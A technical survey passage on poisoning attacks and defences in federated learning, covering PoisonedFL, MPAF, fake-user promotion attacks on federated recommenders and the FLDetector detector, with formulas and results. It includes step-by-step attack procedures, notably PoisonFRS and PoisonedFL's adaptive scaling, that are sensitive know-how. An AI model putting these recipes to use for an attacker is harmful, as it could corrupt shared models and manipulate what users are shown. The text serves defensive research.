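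Clipping updates before taking the trimmed mean helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the best clipping bound gave an accuracy of 0.68 under attack, compared with 0.85 for an unclipped model without an attack. A tighter bound narrowed the gap between the attacked and attack-free models, but mainly by shortening genuine updates too, which made the attack-free model much worse.

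### Keeping one direction for the whole of training

Cao and Gong suspected that attacks like Fang's lose some of their effect because the solution found in one round can counteract the previous one. To avoid this, they kept w′ fixed in their own attack, MPAF. Xie and colleagues then measured how often the malicious updates changed sign and found that MPAF has the same problem.

They trained a digit classifier using the trimmed mean to combine updates, with one fake client for every five genuine ones. In each round, they measured the share of coordinates in the malicious update that had changed sign since the previous round. For MPAF, the share was always above 35%. For the Fang attack, it was around 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error rate was high, but above 40% in roughly the last 1,500. By then the attack was cancelling much of its own effect, and the final model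 was accurate.

The reasons probably differ between the two attacks. MPAF pushes the model toward a fixed point, w′, so its push on a parameter reverses once the parameter passes its value in w′. The Fang attack pushes against the direction of the honest clients' updates, which becomes erratic when the model has nearly converged because the genuine gradients are then mostly noise.

Changes of direction greatly reduce how far an attacker can move a parameter. A parameter that moves one unit per round in a constant direction travels 1,000 units in 1,000 rounds. If its direction reverses at random with a probability of 40% each round, it typically ends up about 39 units from where it started. With a probability of 10%, the distance is about 95 units.

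Xie and colleagues' attack, PoisonedFL, removes the reversals. Before training starts, the attacker draws a random vector s with one entry of +1 or −1 for each parameter, and it keeps s for every round. All fake clients send

gₜ = kₜ ⊙ s

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and kₜ contains only sizes, never signs. The direction can be random because a model that moves far enough in almost any direction ends up guessing. Six different random vectors gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

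The difficulty is choosing kₜ. If it is too small, the genuine updates outweigh it, and if it is too large, rules such as Multi-Krum discard the whole update. PoisonedFL splits it into a pattern vₜ of length 1 and an overall size λₜ:

kₜ = λₜ · vₜ

The pattern imitates genuine clients, some of whose parameters change much more than others. The attacker cannot see their updates, but it knows how the global model last changed, Δₜ = wₜ₋₁ − wₜ, and what its own clients sent. It rescales its own update to the length of Δₜ, subtracts it, and takes the absolute values of what is left as an estimate of the genuine part:

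vₜ ∝ | Δₜ − (‖Δₜ‖ / ‖kₜ₋₁‖) · kₜ₋₁ ⊙ s |

The overall size follows the length of the last change, on the assumption that the server will expect something similar in the next round:

λₜ = cₜ · ‖Δₜ‖

The factor cₜ starts at 8, and the attacker uses a statistical test to decide whether to reduce it. The attacker compares the current global model with the one from 50 rounds earlier and counts the parameters that moved in the intended direction. If the server had filtered out the malicious updates, about half would match by chance. In a model with a million parameters, that would be about 500,000 matches, and more than about 501,160 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The attacker treats a count that high as success and leaves cₜ unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker multiplies cₜ by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5, which it reaches after eight failed tests.

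The test makes PoisonedFL hard to block completely. The attacker can see from the global model whether its updates are getting through, so it does not need to know which rule the server uses.

### PoisonedFL against eight defences

Xie and colleagues tested the PoisonedFL attack in a simulation with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, where the server selected 10% of all clients in each round. They ran it on five datasets, against plain averaging and eight defences. The attack raised the test error rate by 15.84 to 90.67 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method, the resulting model performed close to random guessing or worse.

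The table shows percentage test error rates on Purchase, where random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time. It omits the eighth defence, the detector FLDetector, which PoisonedFL also defeated. The attacker in the Fang column saw every genuine update and knew the aggregation rule, while the attackers in the last two columns had access only to the global models.

| Rule | No attack | Fang | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
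|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 8.7 | 97.0 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 8.4 | 70.0 | 35.1 | 53.9 |
| Median | 16.7 | 50.2 | 37.3 | 70.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 11.1 | 16.8 | 12.1 | 73.6 |
| Norm clipping | 8.3 | 20.8 | 26.0 | 70.7 |
| FLTrust | 21.5 | 56.1 | 23.5 | 67.3 |
| FLAME | 12.3 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 28.1 |
| FLCert | 18.3 | 38.9 | 34.9 | 43.6 |

The Purchase dataset was relatively hard for PoisonedFL to attack. On handwritten digits, PoisonedFL raised the error rate of every one of these rules from below 5% to at least 75%. FLAME held up best on Purchase, but its error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 38% to 80%. An older attack clearly did more damage than PoisonedFL in only two cases. One was the trimmed mean on Purchase, where the older attack had far more information.

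The rules failed in different ways. The trimmed mean and the median limit the shift in each coordinate, but the shift has the same sign in every round, so it accumulates. The same applies to norm clipping, even though Xie and colleagues set the bound in each round to the average length of the genuine updates, which a real server would not know. Multi-Krum let through about 32% of the malicious updates on Purchase, and FLAME about 44%. FLTrust gave malicious updates an average trust score of 0.008, compared with 0.007 for genuine ones, so its reference dataset did not help it tell them apart.

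The adaptive size matters mainly against rules that discard whole updates. When Xie and colleagues replaced it with a fixed factor of 100,000, the attack worked about as well against the median, the trimmed mean and norm clipping, but much worse against Multi-Krum.

They also tried a countermeasure in which the server shrinks the model's total change since the start of training to a fixed length. The error rate fell but remained high, because shortening the total change does not correct its direction.

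### How many malicious clients to plan for

In PoisonedFL's main test, one client in six was fake. Shejwalkar and colleagues, half of whom worked at Google, argue that attackers of real systems would control a far smaller share. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients, a share some attack papers assume, would control 250 million phones. The researchers estimate a cost of $25 per phone, or over $6 billion in total. Controlling even 0.01% of clients would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to evade security software and keep up with changes to the app, and could probably earn more by using the phones for fraud.

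They therefore assume that at most 0.01% of clients send arbitrary updates and at most 0.1% only train on doctored data, which takes less access to the device. FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters. With these shares of malicious clients, plain averaging gave the following accuracies, in per cent.

| Dataset | No attack | Doctored data, 0.1% of clients | Arbitrary updates, 0.01% of clients |
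|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence, which is too strong a claim. They also describe a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service, and accuracy on FEMNIST fell by ten points. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With a robust rule, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings even when 1% of clients were malicious, and norm clipping protected the model as well as more complicated rules did.

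Their estimate of how many clients the attacker controls rests on the explicit assumption that the operator already prevents Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many clients. They argue that if someone can run millions of fake accounts, the operator should fix that before using federated learning at all.

Cao and Gong reject this assumption. They accept that compromising phones is expensive, but argue that the small percentages do not apply to fake clients, which cost much less. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) similarly places fake-client attacks at one end of a range of costs and impacts, where the attacker needs the least knowledge and ability. Cao and Gong add that security concerns the worst case, and that a single compromised client can ruin a plain average if the server selects it near the end of training. That argument is weaker in practice, because an operator who tests the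 model before releasing it would probably notice a sudden collapse and could restore the model from a few rounds earlier.

The disagreement is therefore largely about who can join. Both sides accept that poisoning is unlikely among a few banks or hospitals that have verified one another. For phones, the likelihood of poisoning depends on how well the operator can confirm that a client is a real device running the real app.

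The number of clients also explains much of the difference between the experiments. Clipped updates that always push in the same direction add up in proportion to the share of malicious clients. Over 10,000 rounds with a learning rate of 1, a malicious share of 0.01% adds up to one full clipped update, and a share of one in six adds up to nearly 1,700. Genuine clients also correct some of the damage as it happens, which is much easier when the push is smaller.

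A very small share of malicious clients would also make PoisonedFL harder to run, because the attacker has to see the global model in consecutive rounds to measure how it changes. With 6,500 clients per round, as in the Japanese Gboard model, and 0.01% of clients malicious, the server would select at least one malicious client in just under half of the rounds.

A small number of malicious clients is less reassuring for targeted attacks, which Shejwalkar and colleagues did not study. The eight clients that maintained a backdoor in the word predictor were 0.01% of the total, the share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. The server in that experiment used plain averaging without clipping, so an operator should at least clip updates even if fake clients seem unlikely.

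An attacker may also prefer to do less damage, so planning only for attacks that ruin the model is not enough. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) introduces an attack that aims for a chosen amount of damage. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator may never notice a loss of a few points of accuracy, because they have no way of knowing how accurate the model would otherwise have been.

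An operator who reliably verifies devices can reasonably plan for 0.01% to 0.1% of clients being malicious and use norm clipping. An operator who cannot verify them should test the system with at least several per cent of fake clients, including an attack that pushes the model in the same direction over thousands of rounds. Simple defences worked well against 1% malicious clients in tests that predate PoisonedFL, so those results do not show that the defences would withstand it.

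## How fake users push an item in a federated recommender

To promote one item, an attacker needs to change only one vector, the target item's embedding vₐ. The item enters user u's top five when its score pᵤ · vₐ exceeds that of the user's fifth-ranked item. The attacker cannot see genuine user embeddings, but it can manage without them if it knows roughly where they point on average. Summed over all n users, the target's score is

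Σ pᵤ · vₐ = n · (p̄ · vₐ)

where p̄ is the mean user embedding. Moving vₐ in the direction of p̄ therefore raises the total fastest. Popular items tend to lie in that direction already, because training moves an item towards the users who like it.

Four published attacks use different information to find this direction. FedRecAttack needs some of the genuine users' interactions, and PipAttack needs information about which items are popular. PSMU uses made-up interaction data for its fake users. PoisonFRS, the attack by Yin and colleagues, uses only the item embeddings that the server sends out.

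### Estimating users from public interactions

Many platforms show some of what their users do, such as likes, follows and comments, while keeping clicks and purchases private. Rong, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecAttack*, use this public part, D′, to estimate the user embeddings. In each round the attacker takes the item embeddings V from the server and looks for the user embeddings that fit the public interactions best:

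Û = the U that minimises L(U, V; D′)

L is the pairwise ranking loss that genuine devices use, so the attacker trains user embeddings as those devices do, but with much less data.

The attacker then works out how to change the item embeddings. For each estimated user, let x be the lowest score in the user's top K minus the target's score. The attacker minimises the sum of g(x) over all users, where

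g(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and eˣ − 1 if x < 0

While the target item is outside the recommendation list, g has a slope of 1 and the attack pushes at full strength. Once the target is inside the list, the slope falls to 0.37 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. The attack therefore nearly stops pushing soon after the target enters the list, which limits the damage to other recommendations.

Finally, the malicious users divide the resulting gradient among themselves. Each sends updates for at most 60 items, including the target, and limits the length of each item's update to 1.

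Rong and colleagues measured an exposure ratio, which is essentially the hit ratio (HR) when there is a single target item. On MovieLens-100K, with 5% malicious users and 1% of interactions public, the target's HR@5 was 0.94. Making 10% of interactions public raised it only to 0.99. With no public interactions, HR@5 was 0.00 on all three datasets.

When 1% of interactions are public, the attacker sees about one film per user in MovieLens-100K, where users average 106 interactions. On Steam, where they average 31, it sees about one game for every three users, yet HR@5 was still 0.98. This is too little data to describe each user's taste, so the attack probably works because the public interactions together reveal which items are popular, and therefore roughly the direction of p̄.

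The share of malicious users mattered more. On MovieLens-100K, HR@5 rose from 0.004 to about 0.69 when that share went from 2% to 3%. The attack was easier on sparser data, and on Steam even a crude method worked. The fake users, 5% of the total, trained honestly on invented histories made up of the target and the most popular games, and HR@5 reached 0.72. On MovieLens-100K, HR@5 was only 0.001 with the same method.

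### Imitating popular items or inventing users

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PipAttack*, make the target's embedding resemble those of popular items. The attacker sorts items into popularity classes, using visible clues such as charts or sales figures, and trains a small neural network to predict an item's class from its embedding. The malicious users then choose updates that minimise

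L = L_exp + α · L_pop + γ · L_dis

L_exp is low when the malicious users' own models score the target highly. L_pop is low when the network places the target in the most popular class. L_dis is low when the malicious updates stay close to what these users would have sent honestly.

With 10% malicious users on MovieLens-1M, or 5% on a dataset of Amazon phone products, the target reached every user's top five. The experiment took the popularity classes from the full dataset, so the attacker had better information than public clues might provide. L_pop mainly made the attack faster. Without it, and with 20% malicious users, the target still reached every user's top five, but took 17 epochs on MovieLens-1M and 14 on Amazon, much longer than the full attack. Removing L_exp severely weakened the attack.

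With the same 20%, PipAttack kept HR@5 at 1.0 against the trimmed mean and against Bulyan, a rule that selects updates with Multi-Krum and then takes their trimmed mean.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether PipAttack harms other recommendations. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy remained competitive. Rong and colleagues call the attack easy to notice, because the share of MovieLens-1M users whose hidden test item reached the top ten was 0.59 without an attack and 0.44 with 10% malicious users. But the share stayed between 0.43 and 0.45 for all four rival model poisoning attacks they tested, with either 10% or 40% malicious users. If the attacks had caused the drop, it should have grown with the number of malicious users. Rong and colleagues ran the rival attacks under PipAttack's settings, which use a neural network to compute scores, so a different recommender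 may account for much of the drop.

Yuan and colleagues designed both HiCS and the PSMU attack. As Yin and colleagues describe PSMU, each fake user picks random items as its interaction history, trains a user embedding on them, and changes the target item's embedding so that the fake users score it highly. The attack relies on the assumption that an item fake users score highly will also appeal to genuine users.

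Random histories imitate real users poorly when data are sparse. The average Yelp user has rated about 39 of 25,602 items, and 39 items picked at random will mostly be obscure. In Yin and colleagues' tests on Yelp, PSMU's HR@5 was 0.00 even with 10% fake users.

### PoisonFRS step by step

PoisonFRS avoids both user data and popularity data by making an assumption about the embeddings. Most items are unpopular, so the average of all item embeddings should resemble an unpopular item, and the items least like that average are probably popular. The server in Yin and colleagues' system adds updates instead of subtracting them, so a fake user sends the change it wants the server to make. The attacker carries out the first three steps once, in the round s when the attack starts, and repeats the other two in every later round:

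1. average all m item embeddings, v̄ = (1/m) · Σ vᵢ;
2. compute the inner product vᵢ · v̄ for every item and select the k items with the smallest values;
3. set a goal for the target, v* = λ · (mean of the k selected embeddings), with λ greater than 1;
4. have every fake user send v* − vₐ as its update for the target, which moves the target towards v*;
5. have every fake user also send vᵢˢ − vᵢ for some filler items, where vᵢˢ is the item's embedding in round s, which moves these items back to where they were.

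Suppose there are nine unpopular items at (0.3, 0.1) and one popular item at (−0.6, 0.8). The average is (0.21, 0.17). Its inner product is 0.08 with each unpopular item and 0.01 with the popular item, so an attacker using k = 1 picks the popular item. With λ = 3, the target's goal is (−1.8, 2.4). A user at (−0.5, 0.5) scores the popular item 0.7 and, once the target reaches its goal, scores the target 2.1.

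The factor λ puts the target above the items it imitates. With λ = 1, the target would only tie with the popular item. But scaling also lowers scores that are already negative. A user with different tastes, at (0.5, 0.2), would score the target −0.42 and the unpopular items 0.17. A larger λ would put the target further down this user's list.

The goal v* is fixed, while genuine users keep raising the scores of items they like, so those items can eventually overtake the target. Fake users therefore choose as filler the items whose embeddings have changed most since round s and pull them back. Updating 59 other items also makes a fake user look more like a genuine one.

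The published formula for the filler updates, vᵢ − vᵢˢ, has the wrong sign and would push the items further from their old positions, so Step 5 follows the stated aim instead. The discrepancy probably had little effect on the results, because changing the number of filler items from 0 to 199 made hardly any difference on Yelp.

### Do popular items lie far from the average?

PoisonFRS picks items by how small their inner product with the average is, not by how far they are from it, so it works only if popular items point in a different direction from the rest. If the popular item in the example were at (0.9, 0.3), in the same direction as the others but three times as long, the average would be (0.36, 0.12). The popular item would still be the furthest from the average, but its inner product with the average would be 0.36, compared with 0.12 for the unpopular items, so the attacker would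 pick an unpopular one.

Training with the pairwise loss can produce this pattern, because the loss moves liked items towards the user embedding and comparison items away from it. An item that many people like mostly moves towards users, while an obscure item appears mainly as a comparison and moves away from them. If the server averages the updates for each item separately, as in the experiments by Yin and colleagues, the many obscure items pull the overall average away from p̄. Popular items then have small or negative inner products with that average. The pattern also requires users to share some tastes, because otherwise p̄ would be close to zero.

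The argument fails if the server sums the updates instead, as in the system Rong and colleagues describe. Each pair then moves one item's embedding by some vector and another's by the opposite vector, so the average of all item embeddings stays at its random initial value and contains little information about popularity. This follows from the update equations and suggests that PoisonFRS would be less reliable against such a server.

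The experimental support for the assumption is indirect. In the PipAttack study, Zhang and colleagues plotted a federated recommender's item embeddings during training and found that items gradually formed separate clusters by popularity. A classifier predicted an item's popularity class from its embedding with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.8. The embeddings therefore contain information about popularity, but the classifier learned from labelled examples, which PoisonFRS does not have.

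The success of PoisonFRS is stronger evidence, since copying an unpopular item would hardly put the target into most users' lists. On Yelp, the attack also worked better when it began in round 150 or 200 than in round 50, which fits the gradual separation in the PipAttack plots. The attacker only needs to identify popular items roughly. HR@5 was below 0.6 with k = 1, peaked at about 0.75 with k = 5, and then fell, but Yin and colleagues describe the attack as highly effective even at k = 200.

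### PoisonFRS against six aggregation rules

Yin and colleagues tested PoisonFRS, with λ = 10 and k = 5, on four datasets ranging from Steam (3,753 users) to MovieLens-20M (138,493 users). They compared it with FedRecAttack, PipAttack, PSMU and five attacks from research on centralised recommenders, where fake users can only supply false interactions.

The table shows the target's HR@5 under PoisonFRS for each aggregation rule. Fake users made up 0.03% of users, except in the last column.

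| Rule | Steam | Yelp | MovieLens-20M | MovieLens-10M | MovieLens-10M, 0.05% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Norm clipping | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Krum | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| HiCS | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.99 |

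These shares correspond to very few accounts. On Steam, 0.03% of users is a single fake user, and on Yelp it is about four. On Yelp, with 0.05%, or about seven fake users, the target reached 73% of genuine users under plain averaging and 74% under HiCS. The median, norm clipping and HiCS offered real protection only on MovieLens-10M with about 21 fake users, and none of the rules helped there against 35.

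It is surprising that one fake user could defeat the median or Krum, because even an item with few ratings receives some genuine updates as a comparison item. Yelp users updated 76 items each on average, about twice the number they had rated, so each user seems to have kept one comparison item for every rated one. If users chose comparison items at random, about 22 genuine users would update the target, and four fake users would be far from a majority.

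Random selection may explain the result, because it can give fake users a temporary majority. If the server draws only a small share of the users in each round, a fake user will sometimes be the only one to update the target. The average, the median and Krum then all return the fake update unchanged. That update covers the whole distance to v*, so one such round is enough to move the target there.

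On Yelp, adding more fake users strengthened the attack only slightly. HR@5 was 0.72 with four fake users (0.03%) and 0.81 with more than 1,400 (10%). With four fake users, HR@50 was only 0.73, so nearly every user either had the target item in the top 5 or did not have it in the top 50.

The scaling by λ explains this. With a large λ, the target outranks almost everything for users whose embeddings have a positive inner product with v*, and falls to the bottom for everyone else. The inner product was probably positive for about three quarters of Yelp users. Increasing λ raised HR@5 only up to about λ = 10, which fits this explanation. HiCS and norm clipping limit only how far an item embedding moves in each round. A server that limited the embedding's length would remove much of the attacker's advantage.

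The other attacks did much worse with so few fake users. Apart from PoisonFRS, only FedRecAttack exceeded an HR@5 of 0.2 with at most 0.5% fake users, and it failed on both of the large MovieLens datasets. HiCS reduced FedRecAttack's HR@5 from 0.91 to 0.28 on Steam with 0.1% fake users, but raised it from 0.20 to 0.53 on Yelp with 0.05%. The increase may occur because HiCS delays genuine updates to competing items, so those items rise more slowly.

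An attacker with many fake users can succeed without any special method. When 10% of Yelp users were fake and trained honestly on the target item, a few popular items and many random ones, HR@5 was 0.62. FedRecAttack reached only 0.56 with the same number of fake users.

### The ranking of attacks depends on the recommender

*Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same four attacks against a different recommender and ranked them in almost the opposite order. The table's two middle columns show the target's HR@5 in Yin and colleagues' tests, with plain averaging and 0.5% fake users. The last column comes from *Spattack*'s test with 0.1% malicious users and leaves out a small group of users that the paper's own attack aimed at.

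| Attack | Extra information the attacker needs | Yelp | MovieLens-10M | MovieLens-1M (Yan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRecAttack | Some genuine interactions | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| PipAttack | Item popularity | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| PSMU | None, but invents user data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| PoisonFRS | None | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Yan and colleagues do not explain why PoisonFRS failed, but their recommender is a likely cause. It feeds the user and item embeddings into a small neural network that computes the score, so multiplying an item embedding by ten no longer multiplies its score by ten. The direction of an embedding also has no fixed meaning, because the network can learn to treat any direction as favourable. PoisonFRS and FedRecAttack come from studies that used inner products, while the PipAttack study used a neural network. In a neural recommender, malicious clients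 can also alter the network's shared weights, which PoisonFRS does not do.

Using a neural network does not by itself protect a recommender. Yan and colleagues also tested PIECK, which identifies popular items by how fast and how much their embeddings change during training. The stronger of its two versions reached 58% of the users in the last column of the table, and it needs no popularity data or genuine interactions. Operators should therefore test several attacks on the recommender they use, because an attack that fails against one kind of model may succeed completely against another.

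### Making recommendations worse for everyone

An untargeted attack on a recommender has to disturb many items, including popular ones. Genuine users send most of the updates for popular items, so the attacker loses the advantage it has when targeting an obscure item. Mi and colleagues list two untargeted attacks, UA-FedRec and ClusterAttack, in their survey of federated recommenders.

ClusterAttack pulls the item embeddings into a few dense clusters. Items in the same cluster then get nearly equal scores, so the recommender can no longer rank them properly. For example, for a user at (0.8, 0.2), an item at (1, 0) scores 0.8 and an item at (0, 1) scores 0.2. If the attack moves both items to (0.5, 0.5), they both score 0.5. The attack depends more on how tightly the items are packed than on the direction in which each cluster moves, so the attacker does not need to know what users like.

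UA-FedRec attacks news recommenders, which compute an article's embedding from its text. Malicious clients send updates that push the embeddings of similar articles apart and bring those of unrelated articles together. For the part of the model that represents users, they send updates that point in the opposite direction from genuine ones. They also overstate how many training examples they hold, within a plausible range, so that a weighted average gives their updates more influence. An operator can remove that advantage by giving all clients equal weight.

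### Aiming at one group of users

A promotion attack can also target only some users. Yan and colleagues give the example of a seller who wants to advertise health supplements to older people without drawing attention by showing the supplements to everyone. In their attack, Spattack, the attacker chooses a few items that suggest a user belongs to the group, such as medications and walking sticks, and targets the users who have interacted with all of them.

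The attacker cannot see who these users are, so each malicious client creates synthetic user embeddings of two kinds. It trains the first kind to like the chosen items and the second kind to like random other items. It then changes the target's embedding to minimise

L = −Σ ln r(target group) − Σ ln(1 − r(other users))

where r is the predicted probability, between 0 and 1, that a synthetic user will interact with the target item. The first sum raises the target's score for synthetic members of the group, and the second lowers it for everyone else.

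This basic version failed completely on MovieLens-1M and Steam, where the target reached nobody's top ten in either group. The two kinds of user overlap too much, since older people also buy ordinary products and younger people also buy medicine. The full attack makes four changes:

- it pushes the two kinds of synthetic user embedding apart until they are at least a set distance from each other;
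- it adds the items most similar to the chosen ones, which gives a fuller picture of the group's tastes;
- it moves the target's embedding towards the embeddings of these items;
- it adjusts the weights of the two sums during training according to how highly each kind of synthetic user ranks the target.

With these changes, the target item entered the top five of every user in the target group on all three datasets, when only 0.1% or 0.2% of users were malicious. The table shows how many users outside the group also received it.

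| Dataset | Malicious users | Target group, top five | Other users, top five | Other users, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 38.4% |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Steam | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

The percentages make the attack look more selective than it is because the target groups were small. On MovieLens-100K, the group had only seven users. The 6.3% of other users who had the item in their top five amounts to about 59 people, or about eight for every group member. On Steam, the percentages are consistent with a group of 61 and about 230 outsiders who had the item in their top five. The 100% success rate on MovieLens-100K is also weak evidence because it comes from seven users, although the attack achieved the same rate on the other two datasets.

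The attacker can make the group more specific by choosing more items, but the group then shrinks quickly. On MovieLens-100K, the group had 30 users with five items, seven users with ten, and two users with fifteen. The share of users outside the group who had the target item in their top five recommendations fell only from 10.2% to 5.7%.

Spattack barely affected the rest of the recommendations. On MovieLens-1M, the hidden test item reached the top ten for 7.85% of users with the attack and 7.83% without it, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would see almost no change.

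Yan and colleagues also tested seven defences. One of them, the median, kept the target out of the group's top ten on both MovieLens datasets, but it made recommendations worse and failed when 1% or more of users were malicious. On Steam, where each item has fewer genuine users, the target reached the top ten of everyone in the group whichever defence was used.

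## Detecting malicious clients from their updates over time

An honest client computes all its updates from the same data, so its next update is largely predictable from its last one. Updates that a client makes up lack this consistency because they aren't computed from data. A server that keeps past updates can therefore predict each client's next update and look for clients whose updates repeatedly deviate from the predictions.

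### Predicting the next update

Suppose client i takes part in rounds t − 1 and t. If its data stay the same, its gradient changes only because the model has changed. The Hessian Hᵢ(w), the matrix of second derivatives of the client's loss, gives the rate at which each coordinate of the gradient changes with each parameter. Adding up these changes along the straight line from wₜ₋₁ to wₜ gives

gₜⁱ = gₜ₋₁ⁱ + H̄ᵢ · (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

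H̄ᵢ = ∫₀¹ Hᵢ(wₜ₋₁ + x · (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)) dx

This is a form of the mean value theorem, and the integrated Hessian H̄ᵢ is the average Hessian along the line.

For example, a model might have one parameter and a client the loss (w − 1)². The gradient is 2(w − 1), which is 4 at w = 3, and the second derivative is 2 everywhere. If the server moves the model from w = 3 to w = 2.5, the predicted gradient is 4 + 2 · (−0.5) = 3, which matches the true gradient. If the client reports −10 instead, its report differs from the prediction by 13.

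The formula needs an average because the curvature of most losses varies. For the loss w⁴, the gradient falls from 32 at w = 2 to 27.44 at w = 1.9. Using the second derivative at the starting point, 48, gives an estimate of 27.20 for the new gradient, while using the average over the step, 45.64, gives the correct value of 27.44.

The formula is exact only for a client that uses all its data in every round. Phones often train on small random batches or take several steps before sending an update, so an honest client's update will usually differ slightly from the prediction.

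### Estimating the curvature from past rounds

The server cannot compute the Hessian because it has no data. It could not store it either, since a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. But the prediction requires only the product of the Hessian and one vector, the last change in the model. L-BFGS, a standard method in numerical optimisation, estimates that product from a few stored differences.

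For each of the last N rounds, the server keeps the change in the global model, Δw, and the change in the aggregated update, Δg. Each pair is an observation of the Hessian at work, because Δg ≈ H̄ · Δw. L-BFGS starts with the guess B = σI, which assumes the same curvature in every direction, and sets σ from the latest pair:

σ = (Δw · Δg) / (Δw · Δw)

It then corrects B with one stored pair at a time, oldest first:

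B ← B − (BΔw)(BΔw)ᵀ / (ΔwᵀBΔw) + ΔgΔgᵀ / (ΔgᵀΔw)

The subtracted term removes the old estimate of the curvature along Δw, and the added term replaces it with the observed curvature. Multiplying the new B by Δw gives exactly Δg. The server never writes B out in full, because it can compute the product of B and a vector from inner products with the stored vectors and the inverse of a matrix with 2N rows. With ten pairs of vectors and a million parameters, it stores 20 million numbers.

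The estimate is reliable only in directions the model has recently moved. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures of 2 and 6, and the server has stored one pair, Δw = (1, 0) and Δg = (2, 0). Then σ is 2, and the correction leaves B unchanged. For a step of (0, 0.5), the server predicts that the second coordinate of the gradient will rise by 1, but the actual rise is 3. If the server adds a second pair, Δw = (0, 1) and Δg = (0, 6), the estimate becomes exact.

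### From prediction errors to a verdict

*FLDetector* (2022) introduced a detector based on these predictions. In each round the server

1. predicts every client's update as ĝₜⁱ = gₜ₋₁ⁱ + B · (wₜ − wₜ₋₁), with the same B for all clients;
2. measures how far each client's actual update is from its prediction, and divides these distances by their sum;
3. averages each client's result over the last N rounds to get a suspicion score;
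4. tests whether the scores form more than one cluster and, if they do, splits the clients into two clusters and removes the one with the higher average score.

Using a single B saves storage and computation, but it makes honest clients with unusual data look more suspicious. If another client's loss is 3(w − 1)², its gradient falls from 12 at w = 3 to 9 at w = 2.5. A shared curvature of 2 predicts 11, which is off by 2 even though the client is honest. This error is far smaller than 13, but it will recur in every round, and averaging will not remove it.

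Dividing each client's error by the sum of all clients' errors in that round prevents a round with unusually large errors from dominating the average. If four clients are off by 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 13, their shares of the total are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.93. Averaging these shares across rounds protects a genuine client that sends one odd update.

The cluster test checks whether the scores group more tightly than random scores over the same range would. If there is no clear grouping, the server removes no clients. The operator therefore doesn't have to choose a threshold. However, the test can show only that two groups differ, so the server assumes the less predictable group is malicious.

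The prediction also requires a recent update from the same client. When Xie and colleagues tested FLDetector, every client took part in all 300 rounds. The server then removed the suspected clients and retrained the model from scratch. The phones that trained Google's Japanese keyboard model each took part just over twice on average. The method therefore suits a group of hospitals much better than a population of phones.

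### What FLDetector catches and misses

*FLDetector* reports accurate detection on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, against the Fang attack, LIE and two kinds of backdoor attack. Later tests confirm some of these results and contradict the others.

Xie and colleagues ran tests in which the server used the median both with and without FLDetector, so the results can be compared directly. The table shows test error rates in per cent, with one fake client for every five genuine ones. In the Min-Max attack, the malicious update is no further from any genuine update than the two most distant genuine updates are from each other. Min-Sum sets a similar limit on the sum of squared distances.

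| Attack | Digits, median | Digits, FLDetector and median | Purchase, median | Purchase, FLDetector and median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 4.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Fang | 8.4 | 4.7 | 50.2 | 16.7 |
| MPAF | 8.7 | 4.7 | 37.3 | 16.7 |
| LIE | 4.3 | 6.7 | 16.1 | 37.1 |
| Min-Max | 8.5 | 95.2 | 38.8 | 100.0 |
| Min-Sum | 6.3 | 99.7 | 38.2 | 38.8 |
| PoisonedFL | 86.5 | 90.0 | 70.5 | 99.4 |

FLDetector removed all the damage from Fang and MPAF, even though MPAF's updates follow a fixed rule. The vector λ · (wₜ − w′) is the gradient of the loss (λ/2) · ‖w − w′‖², so an MPAF client behaves like an honest client whose loss has a curvature of λ. But λ is one million by default, and a shared estimate of the curvature will be far from that value.

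Under the Min-Max attack, the error rate on digits was 8.5% with the median alone, but rose to 95.2% when the server also removed the clients that FLDetector flagged. This probably happened because the server removed genuine clients, which left the fake ones with a majority.

In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error directly. They ran FLDetector against three backdoor or similar targeted attacks, with 20% of clients malicious. In the scaling attack, the malicious clients trained on images with a trigger but did not enlarge their updates. This version of the LIE attack also carried a backdoor. In the edge attack, the malicious clients trained on unusual examples with false labels, such as photographs of unripe bananas labelled as cucumbers. Each cell shows the percentage of genuine clients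 that FLDetector wrongly flagged, followed by the percentage of malicious clients it missed.

| Dataset | Scaling | LIE | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54 / 85 | 100 / 100 | 80 / 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14 / 10 | 100 / 100 | 56 / 80 |
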